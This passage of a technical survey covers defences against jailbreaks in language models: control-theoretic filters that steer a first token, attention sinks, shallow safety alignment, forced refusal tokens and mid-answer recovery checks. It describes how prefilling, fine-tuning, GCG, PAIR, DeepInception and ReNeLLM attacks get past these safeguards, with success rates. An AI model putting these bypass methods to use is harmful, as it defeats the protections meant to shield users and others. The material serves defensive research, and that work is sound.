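The defender might do better with a P that lets the first token attract more attention, such as the identity, which makes tokens attend most to those nearest in direction. Let δ be the angle between the first token and the last. Before division by the normalising sum, which is the same for all tokens, the first token's sideways pull on the last is exp(cos δ) sin δ. The first token attracts the most attention at δ = 0 but has no sideways pull there, while at 90 degrees it pulls entirely sideways but gets less attention. The pull is greatest, at 1.46, when δ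 is about 52 degrees. A prompt token 52 degrees away on the other side pulls equally hard in the opposite direction, so two such tokens again outweigh the first token.

The main difficulty is that the geometry gives the first token no advantage over any other token. An attacker can therefore match any effect the defender achieves with one vector by using a single vector, and can exceed it by using two.

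To outweigh the rest of the prompt, the first token would need positions that the other tokens cannot reach. Suppose the similarities that determine attention range from −B to B, and the defender can give the first token a similarity of B while the other tokens are stuck at −B. In a prompt of k tokens, the first token then gets 1/(1 + (k − 1)e^(−2B)) of the last token's attention. If k is 100,000, it gets half of the attention when B is about 5.8. But if the other tokens can also reach B, the first token's share can fall to 1/k, however large B is.

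### What clustering results say about the first token

According to several theorems, the first token eventually outweighs the rest of the prompt, even a very long one. For example, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) prove in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* that tokens converge to the first token when the value matrix U is the identity. Their proof covers causal attention without feedforward blocks, with any P and any number of tokens.

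The proof takes the tokens in order, since only the first token moves the second, only the first two move the third, and so on. *Consensus Is All You Get* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada, 2025) describes the same cascade in terms of control theory, with each token joining the ones before it once they have all come together. The paper proves that the tokens converge to a common point under several sets of assumptions.

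This suggests that a defender could fix the first token in the safest direction and wait until the other tokens reach it. In the example with 100 prompt tokens, the last token would leave the safe zone, but it would eventually return from almost every nearby starting position. Since the model uses only the last token's final position, leaving the zone temporarily might not matter.

The collapse to a single cluster can take a very long time, and Karagodin and colleagues remark that it is "seldom observed numerically". In one of their simulations, 200 tokens on a circle had gathered into seven clusters by t = 150 and hardly moved until at least t = 500. They expect the time to the final state to grow exponentially with the square root of β, a parameter that sets how sharply attention concentrates on similar tokens. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and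 colleagues, 2026) starts from an update rule in which one layer counts as one unit of time. On that scale, a model with 100 layers stops long before t = 500.

Karagodin and colleagues therefore consider the long-lived clusters more important in practice than the final state. Their numerical evidence suggests that these clusters form around tokens that start apart from earlier ones. An attacker who could place tokens freely might create such a cluster, and the last token could spend the whole pass near it.

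The result also depends on U being the identity. For other matrices, each token is affected by its own contribution as well as those of earlier tokens, and Karagodin and colleagues point out that a token's weight on itself is often the largest. They conjectured that if U has distinct positive eigenvalues, the tokens end up at two opposite points, given by the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue. Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of this for symmetric matrices whose eigenvectors do not change with depth and whose largest eigenvalue is positive. In this setting the matrix determines where the tokens end up, so placing the first token in the safest direction does not bring the others to it.

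The first token has slightly more influence in Rodríguez Abella and colleagues' result for one head and a constant symmetric U. The tokens converge to the leading eigenvector, and the first token's initial position determines the sign. It therefore selects one of two opposite points, neither of which need be safe. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) finds that in discrete layers, too, the point where the tokens meet always lines up with the leading eigenvector, even with several heads. It confirms the prediction on a real transformer that uses the same weights in every layer.

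These theorems don't cover a first token that a controller keeps moving, so they can't rule out that active steering does better than an undisturbed first token. They show that an advantage can come from position in the sequence, which the equal-attention example, where every token attends to every other, leaves out. But this advantage builds up with depth, which a single pass lacks. When Rodríguez Abella and colleagues repeated their looped tests of GPT-2 XL with random weights, the vectors lined up again. This suggests that the effect is a property of the architecture, though it still took repeated runs through the layers.

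### Does attention to the first token mean influence?

The defender can make a more promising argument from trained models. Many of them give the first token a large share of their attention, regardless of which token it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

*From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in a model with the standard attention formula, the first token received 46% of all attention and was the most attended token for 53% of the combinations of a position and an attention head. If the steered token kept a similar share on adversarial prompts, it could outweigh the rest of the prompt far more easily than a share of 1/k suggests. On the circle with U equal to the identity, a weight of one half at a right angle would be enough to satisfy the threshold condition against any prompt.

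The usual explanation starts from the requirement that attention weights add up to one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and the first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. Consistent with this, *From Attention to Activation* reports that the first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4% when a modified formula let the weights add up to less than one. The same paper reports that when the first ten tokens in a GPT-2 model could attend to one another, an attention sink still formed, but on the fifth token.

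State-space models, which process text without standard attention, show a similar pattern. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) computes an equivalent of attention weights for Falcon-Mamba-7B, using 200 sampled channels out of 4,096 in each layer. The first token's share grows with depth and dominates nearly all the others in the final layers.

A large attention weight on the first token may have little effect, though, if that token absorbs the heads' surplus attention. The first token adds ak1 U y1 to the last token, and training can make U y1 small. Suppose the first token gets 90% of the attention but U y1 has a length of 0.01, while the corresponding vectors for the other tokens all have length 1 and point in the same direction. The first token then adds a vector of length 0.009, and the others together add one of length 0.1, about 11 times as long.

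Researchers disagree about how far this describes real sinks. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, surveys the debate. Some hold that the sink is in effect a way of doing nothing, which regulates how much information the tokens mix as they pass through the layers. According to a more recent analysis, the sink carries structured information about the whole input and shapes the output. Based on these findings together, *BOS Summary* considers the sink a plausible place to intervene.

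Some evidence suggests that a token's influence can go together with the attention it receives. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) changes the first word of a model's answer, keeps the text after it fixed, and measures how much the model's predictions differ at each later position. In its additional tests on a set of maths problems, the positions where the change had more effect also attended more to the first word, for all three pairs of words. This is an association, and it concerns an opening token rather than a steered one.

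A sink that adds nothing could still help a defender by taking attention away from the attacker's tokens. In the 12-token example, if the first token absorbed 90% of the last token's attention without turning it, the other tokens could turn it by no more than 0.1 radians per unit of depth. The last token would need more than ten units to reach 60 degrees, and the pass might end before then. However, harmless prompts would also have less influence on the answer.

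A filter that steers the token can also change how much attention the token receives, because attention depends on the token's vector. Training produced a sink at a particular vector, or a small range of them. A controller that moves the vector towards a direction with more pull may therefore move it away from the direction that attracts attention, as happened on the circle with P equal to the identity. The model may also have learned to use its usual first token as the sink, in which case an extra token in front would not automatically take over that role. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* describes adding dedicated sink tokens as a practical solution to related problems, so a builder who can train the model might create one that is both attended to and steerable.

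An average such as 46% is also a poor guide to the worst prompt. It includes positions near the start of the text, which have few other tokens to attend to (the first position has only itself). An attacker needs only one prompt whose final position attends mainly to tokens other than the first in the heads that affect the safety score.

Attention weights alone don't show whether the first token can outweigh the rest of the prompt. In each layer, a builder can compute the last token's velocity along the gradient of the score and split it into the first token's contribution and the contribution of everything else. The builder can then search for the position of the first token that lowers the total most. If the total at that position still raises the score at the threshold for some prompt, the first token can't outweigh the rest of that prompt, even if it receives most of the attention.

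## Which prompts are covered, and with what margin

Even when the first token has enough influence, the theorem of Silvestre and colleagues guarantees protection only for prompts that produce an admissible starting state. The attacker chooses the starting state by writing the prompt.

### What the check on a prompt measures

To check that a prompt has enough clearance and isn't losing it too fast, the defender needs the safety score at the first layer, the score's gradient and the last token's initial velocity.

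The starting clearance is an odd quantity, though. Before the first layer, the last vector represents only the prompt's final token, because attention has not yet brought in anything from the rest of the text. The classifier rates the prompt followed by the token that the model would predict from this vector. That token may have little to do with the one the model writes after the last layer, so a harmless prompt can fail the check because of a word the model would not have written.

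The defender has some influence over the result, because the last token's velocity depends on where the steered first token starts. In the earlier two-token example, the prompt was inadmissible with the last token at 50 degrees and the first at 110. If the defender starts the first token at 50 degrees instead, the first token has no sideways pull on the last. The clearance then holds steady for the moment, and the same prompt is admissible. Trying several starting positions is therefore worthwhile before treating a prompt as inadmissible, although it helps less with long prompts, where the first token gets a smaller share of the attention.

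### Prompts that fail the check

The simplest policy is to refuse every prompt that fails the check. Singh and colleagues simulate only admissible starts, so their results don't show how much over-refusal this would cause. Some refusals would be unnecessary, because passing the check is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The car that started outside its filter's guarantee, for example, still stopped before the wall. Refusing can also be dangerous when a model is acting for someone rather than answering a question.

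A defender could instead rewrite the prompt and check the new version. This keeps the conversation going, but the model then answers a question that the user did not quite ask. Attackers could also exploit the rewriting, since it may turn a prompt that fails the check into one that passes and still leads to harm.

The third option is to fall back on another mechanism. Pandya and colleagues describe a safety filter as a monitor that evaluates a proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safer one, and a rule for switching between them. They point out that existing guardrails for language models typically provide only the monitor. For text, the fallback could be a fixed refusal, a more cautious model or a filter that acts on every token. A second mechanism costs more to build and run, and needs its own evidence of robustness. The system is only as robust as its weaker branch, because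 an attacker who finds the fallback easier to beat can deliberately write prompts that fail the check.

The same decision comes up again during the answer, because each new token creates a new starting state. If 1% of passes started in an inadmissible state, independently of one another, only about 5% of 300-token answers would finish without a failure. Whatever the defender does with a failing prompt must therefore also work in the middle of a sentence.

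### How far a prompt can move the model

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence on how easily an attacker could find a prompt that starts in a bad state or leads to one. The study treated the prompt as a control input and measured what it could make a model write. For each passage of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a program searched for up to ten tokens to put in front of it that would make a chosen target the model's most probable next token.

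For all three models, which had between 7 and 40 billion parameters, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that came next in the passage. The rate was at least 85% when the target was among the 75 tokens that the model already ranked most likely. When the targets were spread evenly over the model's ranking of its whole vocabulary, the success rate for one of the models, Falcon-7b, was 46%. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after the program added four tokens or fewer.

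These rates are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists. But the experiment covers only a single token of output, which is easier to steer than a whole answer, and it used models from 2023 with no filter running.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on control through one attention layer. Suppose that someone controls n tokens and the rest of the text is fixed. Compute the layer's output at one position from the fixed text alone, and let R be the part of it that is perpendicular to the desired output. No choice of the n tokens can produce the desired output if

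|R| > n · κ,  with κ = e^B σ M / g

Here M is the maximum length allowed for a controlled vector, σ is the largest factor by which the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector, and B is an upper bound on the similarity between a controlled token and a fixed one. g is the sum of the exponentials of the similarities between that position and the fixed tokens, so it tends to grow with the length of the fixed text.

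The theorem applies to both attackers and defenders. With equal attention, vectors of length one and an identity value matrix, κ is one divided by the number of fixed tokens. A defender who controls one token in front of 100 fixed tokens cannot cancel a perpendicular part longer than 0.01. For an attacker who controls 100 tokens and faces 100 fixed tokens, the limit is 1. This fits the earlier finding that the first token's influence shrinks as the prompt grows. The attacker can cancel less than the limit suggests, because the attacker has to choose tokens from the vocabulary, while the defender can use any vector.

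Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, reach a more sweeping conclusion. They restrict attention to meaningful sentences, which they define as those that one could assemble from pieces of text on the Internet. Within that set, they argue, a user can steer a well-trained chatbot to any state almost surely, given enough turns, and so can an adversary. (Tabuada later co-wrote the first-token theorem.)

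Soatto and colleagues' sufficient condition is that, with the rest of the conversation held fixed, every possible reply comes from exactly one choice of the user's input. They postulate that a well-trained model behaves this way, at least when sentences with the same meaning count as one, but they don't derive this from a model's weights. They call the postulate the "most fragile element" of their analysis and say that the experiments needed to test it are not feasible today. The result is therefore a reason to take the attacker seriously, but it doesn't show that a real prompt can reach every state.

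More recent measurements with ordinary prompts suggest the opposite. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories with a given degree of formality and told them after each attempt how far off they were. Without worked examples, none of the models could cover the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples in the first request, all but SmolLM3-3B could by the fifth turn. Control improved with size across models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but even the largest missed the requested value by about 0.25 on a scale from zero to one, compared with an average of 0.33 for a random score.

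The difference arises partly because Cheng and colleagues used requests that a person might type, while Bhargava and colleagues used a program to search for any string that worked. An attacker can search too, so the search experiment is the better guide to the threat, even though it targeted only one token.

Cheng and colleagues also calculate how many samples it takes to map what a model can produce. If outputs are classed only as safe or unsafe, and 368 random inputs yield nothing unsafe, we can be 95% confident that the probability of unsafe output is below 1%. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 takes about 369,000 samples. Cheng and colleagues warn that these guarantees hold only for the distribution the inputs were drawn from, and an attacker's prompts come from a different one.

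Soatto and colleagues suggest acting before the model reaches the boundary, because they think censoring it there may be "too little too late". The defender would simulate several continuations of a partial text, estimate the chance that it will end up toxic, and intervene while that chance is still small. The defender would aim to maximise the number of turns the attacker needs while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. They expect no tractable solution to this problem for current models without further assumptions, and even a solution would only delay the attacker.

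### A filter that keeps its distance

If an attacker can search for prompts near the edge of the admissible set, the original filter leaves little room for error, since it allows the clearance to shrink towards zero. Singh and colleagues replace it with a Barrier Lyapunov filter, which keeps the clearance above a margin ε. The filter uses a penalty V that is small when the clearance is large and becomes infinite as the clearance falls to ε. In their simulation the penalty is

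V(h) = log( h / (h − ε) ),  for h > ε

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3, 1.10 at 0.15 and 2.40 at 0.11. As long as the filter keeps V finite, the clearance stays above the margin.

The penalty can't shrink for ever, because the toxicity score is never negative and the clearance therefore never exceeds γ. Singh and colleagues choose a target clearance hc, between ε and γ, and require only that the penalty's excess over V(hc) decay at a rate β:

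dV/dt ≤ −β ( V(h) − V(hc) )

The defender can translate this into a required rate of recovery for the clearance itself:

dh/dt ≥ w(h),  with w(h) = β ( V(h) − V(hc) ) / |V′(h)|

The clearance has to rise when it is below the target, where w is positive, and may fall only at a limited speed when it is above the target, where w is negative. With the simulation's settings (γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, hc = 0.3 and β = 2), the required rate is 0.10 at a clearance of 0.15, peaks at about 0.12 near a clearance of 0.19, and drops to zero at 0.3.

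The input still cannot change dh/dt directly, so the filter needs the same two-stage construction as before. Let s = dh/dt − w(h) be the surplus over the required rate. The filter keeps s from going negative by requiring ds/dt ≥ −μ(s), where μ is another function of the same kind as α. In the earlier notation, where L is the drift of h1 and q measures the input's effect on it, the requirement is

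L + q · u ≥ b,  with b = ( w′(h) + α′(h) ) · dh/dt − μ(s)

The earlier formula then gives the smallest correction to an ordinary input, with b in place of −α1(h1).

For this filter, a prompt is admissible if its clearance starts above ε and dh/dt is at least w(h). If the clearance starts below the target, it must already be rising. This rule is stricter than the original filter's and excludes some prompts that the original accepts. In the two-token example with the last token at 30 degrees and the first at 90, the clearance falls at a rate of 0.22. The original rule with α(h) = h allows a rate of up to 0.37, but the new one allows only 0.17. For the prompt to be admissible, the defender would have to start the first token at about 72 degrees or nearer to the last token.

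In return, an admissible prompt gets a floor under its clearance:

h(t) ≥ min( h(0), hc )

A prompt that starts at 0.45 can drop no lower than 0.3. One that starts at 0.15 never drops below 0.15, and the decay condition raises it to at least 0.25 after one unit of depth. These floors hold only while the input can move the state and the score isn't flat, and an attacker can try to push the state out of the region where both conditions hold.

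### What the simulation found

Singh and colleagues compared the two filters on their two-token model, which has one attention head. Without a filter's correction, the first token did not move. They ran 150 trials without disturbances, then 40 trials at each strength of an adversarial disturbance added to the input.

| Measure | Original filter | Filter with margin |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the threshold | 0.080 | 0.340 |
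| Mean closest approach | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Control effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Crossed the threshold, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Breached the margin, no disturbance | not applicable | 1.3% |
| Crossed the threshold, disturbance 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Breached the margin, disturbance 0.10 | not applicable | 42% |
| Crossed the threshold, disturbance 0.20 | 78% | 65% |

The new filter kept the state much further from the threshold. At a disturbance of 0.10, it also prevented most of the crossings that occurred with the original filter. At 0.20, the two filters' crossing rates differed by only five trials out of 40, which could easily be due to chance.

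According to the theorem, no undisturbed trial should have breached the margin, but two of the 150 did. Singh and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes the input changes continuously, while the simulation updated it at intervals. The bound b also contains the slope of w, which grows without limit near the margin, so small timing errors matter most there. They consider these errors a plausible cause of the breaches but have not repeated the trials with shorter intervals to check.

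The control effort is the larger worry for a builder. On a circle of radius one, an effort of 24.2 means the first token turns at about 24 radians, or nearly four revolutions, per unit of depth. A real layer can't do that, because normalisation limits its turn to arctan(τ|u|), which is always less than 90 degrees. With τ = 0.1 and an input of 24.2, the token turns 139 degrees in the continuous model, but the layer turns it by only 68.

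All of these results come from one set of attention matrices and one set of filter settings.

### What the disturbance budget covers

Singh and colleagues also prove that their filter tolerates some errors in the input. Suppose the first token receives u + d instead of u, where d is never larger than δ. Let Λ be the largest size of q in the region the guarantee covers. The error then changes the drift of h1 by at most Λδ. A defender who knows Λ and δ can add Λδ to the bound b and keep the full clearance floor. Because Λ is a worst case over the whole region, this added margin may make the filter more aggressive than necessary.

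Without that adjustment, the floor sinks as the disturbance grows. For the choice μ(s) = s, a floor above ε survives as long as

δ ≤ δ* = w_max / Λ

where w_max is the highest required rate of recovery. In the simple two-token model with equal attention, w_max is about 0.117 and Λ is 0.4, so the budget δ* is about 0.29. A disturbance of 0.10 would then lower the floor from 0.30 to about 0.28, provided that the prompt starts above the new floor. Singh and colleagues used different attention matrices, so these numbers don't apply to their trials. They say that their simulation does not yet confirm the budget.

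The budget covers errors in steering the first token, such as rounding in the software that applies the input. The defender runs that software, and an attacker has little influence over it. Most of the errors that a prompt can exploit are outside the budget, so it helps little against attacks.

Unmodelled drift arises because the real model differs from the equations, and an attacker can search for prompts that make the difference largest. The filter computes the drift from the actual prompt, so it already accounts for the ordinary push from the prompt's tokens. An error in the drift changes dh/dt at once, whereas the input affects it only after a delay. Singh and colleagues sketch a condition under which a floor would survive a small drift error, but they say explicitly that it isn't a theorem.

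Bounded input also limits which prompts are covered, because a prompt that makes q small or the drift strong can require a larger correction than a layer can apply.

Discrete layers give the attacker another opening because the state moves between corrections. Silvestre and colleagues show that their continuous model matches one layer up to an error proportional to τ², but the step size of an existing model is fixed. On the circle, a margin of 0.10 covers only the arc from 53 to 60 degrees, or 0.12 radians. With three tokens and equal attention, the first token is strong enough to hold back the prompt. However, a single prompt token at right angles to the last token turns it at one third of a radian per unit of depth. If unopposed, this uses up the margin after 0.36 units, so a prompt that acts strongly within one layer can carry the state across the margin before the next correction takes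 effect. Singh and colleagues suggest tightening b in proportion to the interval between corrections but do not work out by how much.

Random sampling of tokens also falls outside the guarantee. The score rates the text with the predicted next token, but the model may draw a different one. If the predicted token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the chance that the model draws it 20 times in a row is 12%. An attacker can write a prompt that leaves some probability on harmful alternatives and submit it repeatedly. The defender could take the predicted token at every step, or use a score that accounts for every token the model might draw.

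### When the filter runs on an approximate score

A margin can also absorb the errors of a smooth surrogate that stands in for the classifier. Suppose that the surrogate never differs from the original by more than η = 0.05 and that the filter enforces a margin of 0.10 on the surrogate. The clearance according to the original classifier is then at least

0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05

With a threshold of 0.5 and η at 0.05, the original score stays at or below 0.45, which leaves a margin of 0.05. This margin also has to cover any overshoot between layers. If η were 0.12, the margin would be −0.02, and the original score could cross the threshold even with the filter working perfectly.

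A value of η that holds against an attacker is hard to find. It must be the largest error over every position of the last token. The classifier also reads the prompt, so its output as a function of that position changes with the prompt, and η must bound the error for every prompt too. Neither the average nor the largest error on a test collection is a reliable estimate of this maximum, because an attacker can search for prompts on which the two classifiers disagree more.

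Training data can make such disagreements more likely. Soatto and colleagues compare a chatbot whose training data included toxic text with one trained only on harmless text. They expect the second to miss more toxic sentences, so an adversary could push it into toxicity in the same number of turns or fewer. By the same reasoning, a defender who trains a surrogate should include the kinds of text the filter is meant to stop. Even a perfect surrogate would still miss any harmful text that the original classifier fails to recognise.

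## What controlling the first words of an answer achieves

The guarantee for the steered first token depends on a condition that no transformer meets. Nobody has a comparable theorem for the first few tokens of the answer itself, but there is much more experimental evidence about them. In many chat models, these tokens largely determine whether the model refuses a harmful request.

### What safety training changes

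In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. They found that safety training mostly changes the opening tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment.

The comparison needed harmful answers for both models to read. Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests and had a version of GPT-3.5 with its safeguards removed answer them. At each position k of an answer y to a request x, they measured how far apart the two models' predictions were:

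D(k) = KL( P_chat(· | x, y before k) ‖ P_base(· | x, y before k) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the chat model's probability to the base model's, taken over next tokens drawn from the chat model. It is zero when the models agree exactly. For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher in the first few positions than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

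Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, since nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then declines to finish it. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training can rarely penalise what would follow one.

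Making a base model start its answers with a refusal can be enough to make it look safe. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made its answers start with "I apologize", the rate fell to 14.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the corresponding rates were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary writing that text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one.

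An attacker can exploit the same dependence by writing the opening of the model's answer, which researchers call prefilling. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and some commercial services have offered it as a feature. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused nearly all the harmful requests when it wrote its own opening. It produced harmful output for 42.1% of them when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and for 57.0% when given the first 40.

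Protection that depends mostly on a few tokens is also easy to remove with further training. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the opening tokens. In a longer run, penalizing changes to token probabilities, mainly those of the first five tokens, held the rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary training on the same data.

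### Openings and continuations

Let o stand for an opening, such as the first five tokens of an answer. The chance that prompt x leads to harm is a sum over all possible openings:

P(harm | x) = Σ_o P(o | x) · P(harm | x, o)

The first factor is the chance that the model starts with o, and the second is the chance that the answer turns out harmful after that start. Qi and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the first token of a harmful answer but would certainly finish the answer if that token were there. Its chance of producing a harmful answer is zero until somebody supplies the token.

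A filter on the opening tokens controls only the first factor. If it allows only the openings in some set S, the chance of harm becomes a weighted average of P(harm | x, o) over S, which can be as high as the largest value in S. To promise that harm stays below some level ε for every prompt, a defender therefore needs to know that

P(harm | x, o) ≤ ε, for every opening o in S and every prompt x

The safe-opening assumption is that a safe opening keeps the continuation safe whatever the prompt. This is a strong assumption because the model still processes the attacker's entire prompt as it generates the continuation.

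The experiments above don't test whether a safe opening keeps the rest of the answer safe under attack. Those with prefilled harmful openings measure the second factor only for openings that a filter would forbid. Those with refusal openings use openings that a filter would allow, but their prompts were plain requests with no attack. A proper test would fix a safe opening and then attack the model.

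### Fixing a single token

In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for controlling the first words of an answer. Their method, D-STT, sets only one token. An earlier version of the paper had the bolder title *One Trigger Token Is Enough*.

The defender first gives the model 36 harmful requests, collects two refusals of each, and uses GPT-4 to check that they are refusals. The defender then counts how often each token comes first. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, "I" came first in 87.5% of the 72 refusals, "As" in 8.3% and "It" in 4.2%. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, it was always "I". When the model is in use, the filter samples the first token of every answer according to these frequencies, and the model generates the rest normally.

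The word "I" can begin "I cannot help with that" or "I'm glad you asked", so the model can still answer harmless questions. Gu and colleagues call "I" a safety trigger token because, according to them, safety training has tied it to refusal when the request is harmful. The filter also prevents the model from starting with a word like "Sure", which many attacks rely on.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the particular token matters by forcing the answer to begin with "Hi" instead of the trigger token. Under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B was 88% without a filter, 46% with "Hi" and 6% with the trigger token. Disrupting the attack's planned opening lowers the success rate on this model, but the trigger token lowers it much further.

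The evaluation covered eight attacks, each with 50 prompts. The table gives the success rates without and with the filter for four of the attacks, and the average over all eight.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG: a computer search finds a string to append to the request | 98% → 0% | 32% → 0% | 10% → 4% |
| PAIR: another model rewrites the prompt | 88% → 6% | 18% → 0% | 78% → 34% |
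| DeepInception: the request is nested in fiction | 100% → 6% | 10% → 8% | 84% → 38% |
| ReNeLLM: the request is hidden inside another task | 100% → 46% | 0% → 0% | 96% → 38% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 78.5% → 8% | 11% → 1% | 50.8% → 15% |

These are large improvements for such a small change, and the filter added only 2% to the response time of Llama-2-7B-Chat. That model's average score for answer quality on ordinary requests fell by about 1.5%, from 4.11 to 4.05 out of five. Accuracy on school mathematics problems did not change for three of the four models.

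Forcing the token does more harm on some other tasks. Answers to programming problems have to run as code, so Gu and colleagues removed the introductory sentence that the forced token produces. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B solved 63% of the problems instead of 72%, and Gemma-2-9B solved 52% instead of 59%. Gemma-2-9B also refused 20.8% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 12.0%.

### Does a safe opening keep the rest safe?

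For both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the filter always writes "I", so the sum over openings has a single term. The attack success rate with the filter running therefore directly estimates the second factor, the probability of a harmful answer given that opening. Under ReNeLLM, this rate is 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and 40% for Gemma-2-9B. The safe-opening assumption fails for "I", even under attacks that predate the filter.

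The pattern across attacks fits the decomposition. GCG usually tries to make an agreeable opening likely, so it targets the first factor, and the filter nearly eliminates the attack. ReNeLLM presents the harmful request as part of another task, such as completing a story or a program, and this disguise remains after the opening, when the filter no longer acts.

Gu and colleagues analyse one of these failures, in which the prompt asked Vicuna-7B to fill in a piece of code and concealed a key word of the request. The answer began with "I", as the filter required, and continued with a polite remark about having improved the code, followed by the harmful content. Gu and colleagues suggest combining the forced opening with monitoring later in the answer.

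The success rates may also be too low, because an attack counts as a failure whenever the answer contains a phrase from a list of refusals, and a harmful answer can contain such a phrase too. For one attack on the unfiltered Qwen2.5-7B, this method gave a success rate of 18%, but GPT-4 rated the same answers an average of 4.34 for harmfulness on a scale from one to five. With the filter, GPT-4's average rating fell to 1.20, so the filter did help against this attack.

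For another attack on the same model, the filtered success rate was 4%, or two answers out of 50, but the average harmfulness score was 1.76. If the other 48 answers had all scored one, the average could have been at most 1.16, so at least eight of these supposed refusals must have scored higher. Two people read 50 supposedly harmless answers from each model and found no harmful continuations. This is hard to reconcile with the scores unless GPT-4 scored too strictly or the sample missed the harmful answers.

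Gu and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for their filter. It searched for strings that would make the model continue "I" with an offer to help, and it failed on all 20 requests for each of the four models. However, they optimised the strings only on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already the hardest of the four to attack, and reused them on the others. In their example, Llama-2-7B-Chat offered to help and then refused in the next sentence, so the model can sometimes recover from an agreeable opening by itself.

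A longer fixed opening would leave less room for a harmful continuation, as the base models showed with "I apologize, but I cannot", but also less room for a useful one. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with no filter, fixing two tokens lowered the quality score by 11% and fixing four lowered it by 23.5%. Fixing four tokens reduced average harmfulness by only about 3% more than fixing one.

A defender can avoid most of this cost by forcing a refusal only when a detector flags the prompt. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* describes such a design, which inserts one or two refusal tokens and guarantees "first-token safety" for the flagged prompts. That guarantee covers the first factor alone. The detector also becomes a target, because an unflagged prompt meets no filter. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time without a filter and 2% of the time after a forced refusal, and the detector misses one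 attack prompt in ten. The overall success rate is then

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 2% = 9.8%

Most of this comes from the missed prompts, and an attacker who learns which prompts the detector misses can use only those.

### Recovering partway through an answer

A defender can also lower the second factor by training the model to abandon a harmful answer it has already started. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples, each with a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. During training, the harmful beginning was empty half of the time and otherwise between one and 100 tokens long. To preserve the model's usefulness, they mixed in ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers.

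After this training, a prefilled opening of 40 tokens led to harmful answers in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0%. GCG's success rate on one collection of requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

The protection weakens as the harmful text gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled answers with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text. After 500 tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, while the original model refused in about 1% or fewer. The training did not reduce the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the prompt automatically, which was 94% against the retrained model and 92% against the original.

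Further training also weakened this protection. After 50 steps on harmless instructions, the refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. A company that adapts a protected model for its own use could remove the protection without noticing.

Zhang and colleagues' method, which has two versions, does not change the model's weights. Each of a chat model's turns opens with a short marker, and in training the model's refusals come right after it. The method inserts this marker again in the middle of an answer, which often makes the model re-evaluate what it is writing.

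In the version called Rethinking, the system pauses about every 100 tokens, copies the text so far, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens from it. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the answer. In the Linear Probe version, a simple classifier reads the model's internal vector at the inserted marker, without any extra text being generated, and stops the answer if the vector indicates harm.

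On the 500-token test, Gemma-2-9B refused in 79% to 94% of cases with Rethinking and in 99.7% to 100% with the Linear Probe. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text, but with the Rethinking marker it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens.

With checks every 25 tokens, the Linear Probe cut the average success rate of four prompt attacks on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

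Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest why checking later helps. The vectors for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt, but the vectors at the inserted marker separated more clearly as the answer grew. A filter on the opening has to act when the model's internal signals of harm are weakest, whereas a later check can also use what the model has written.

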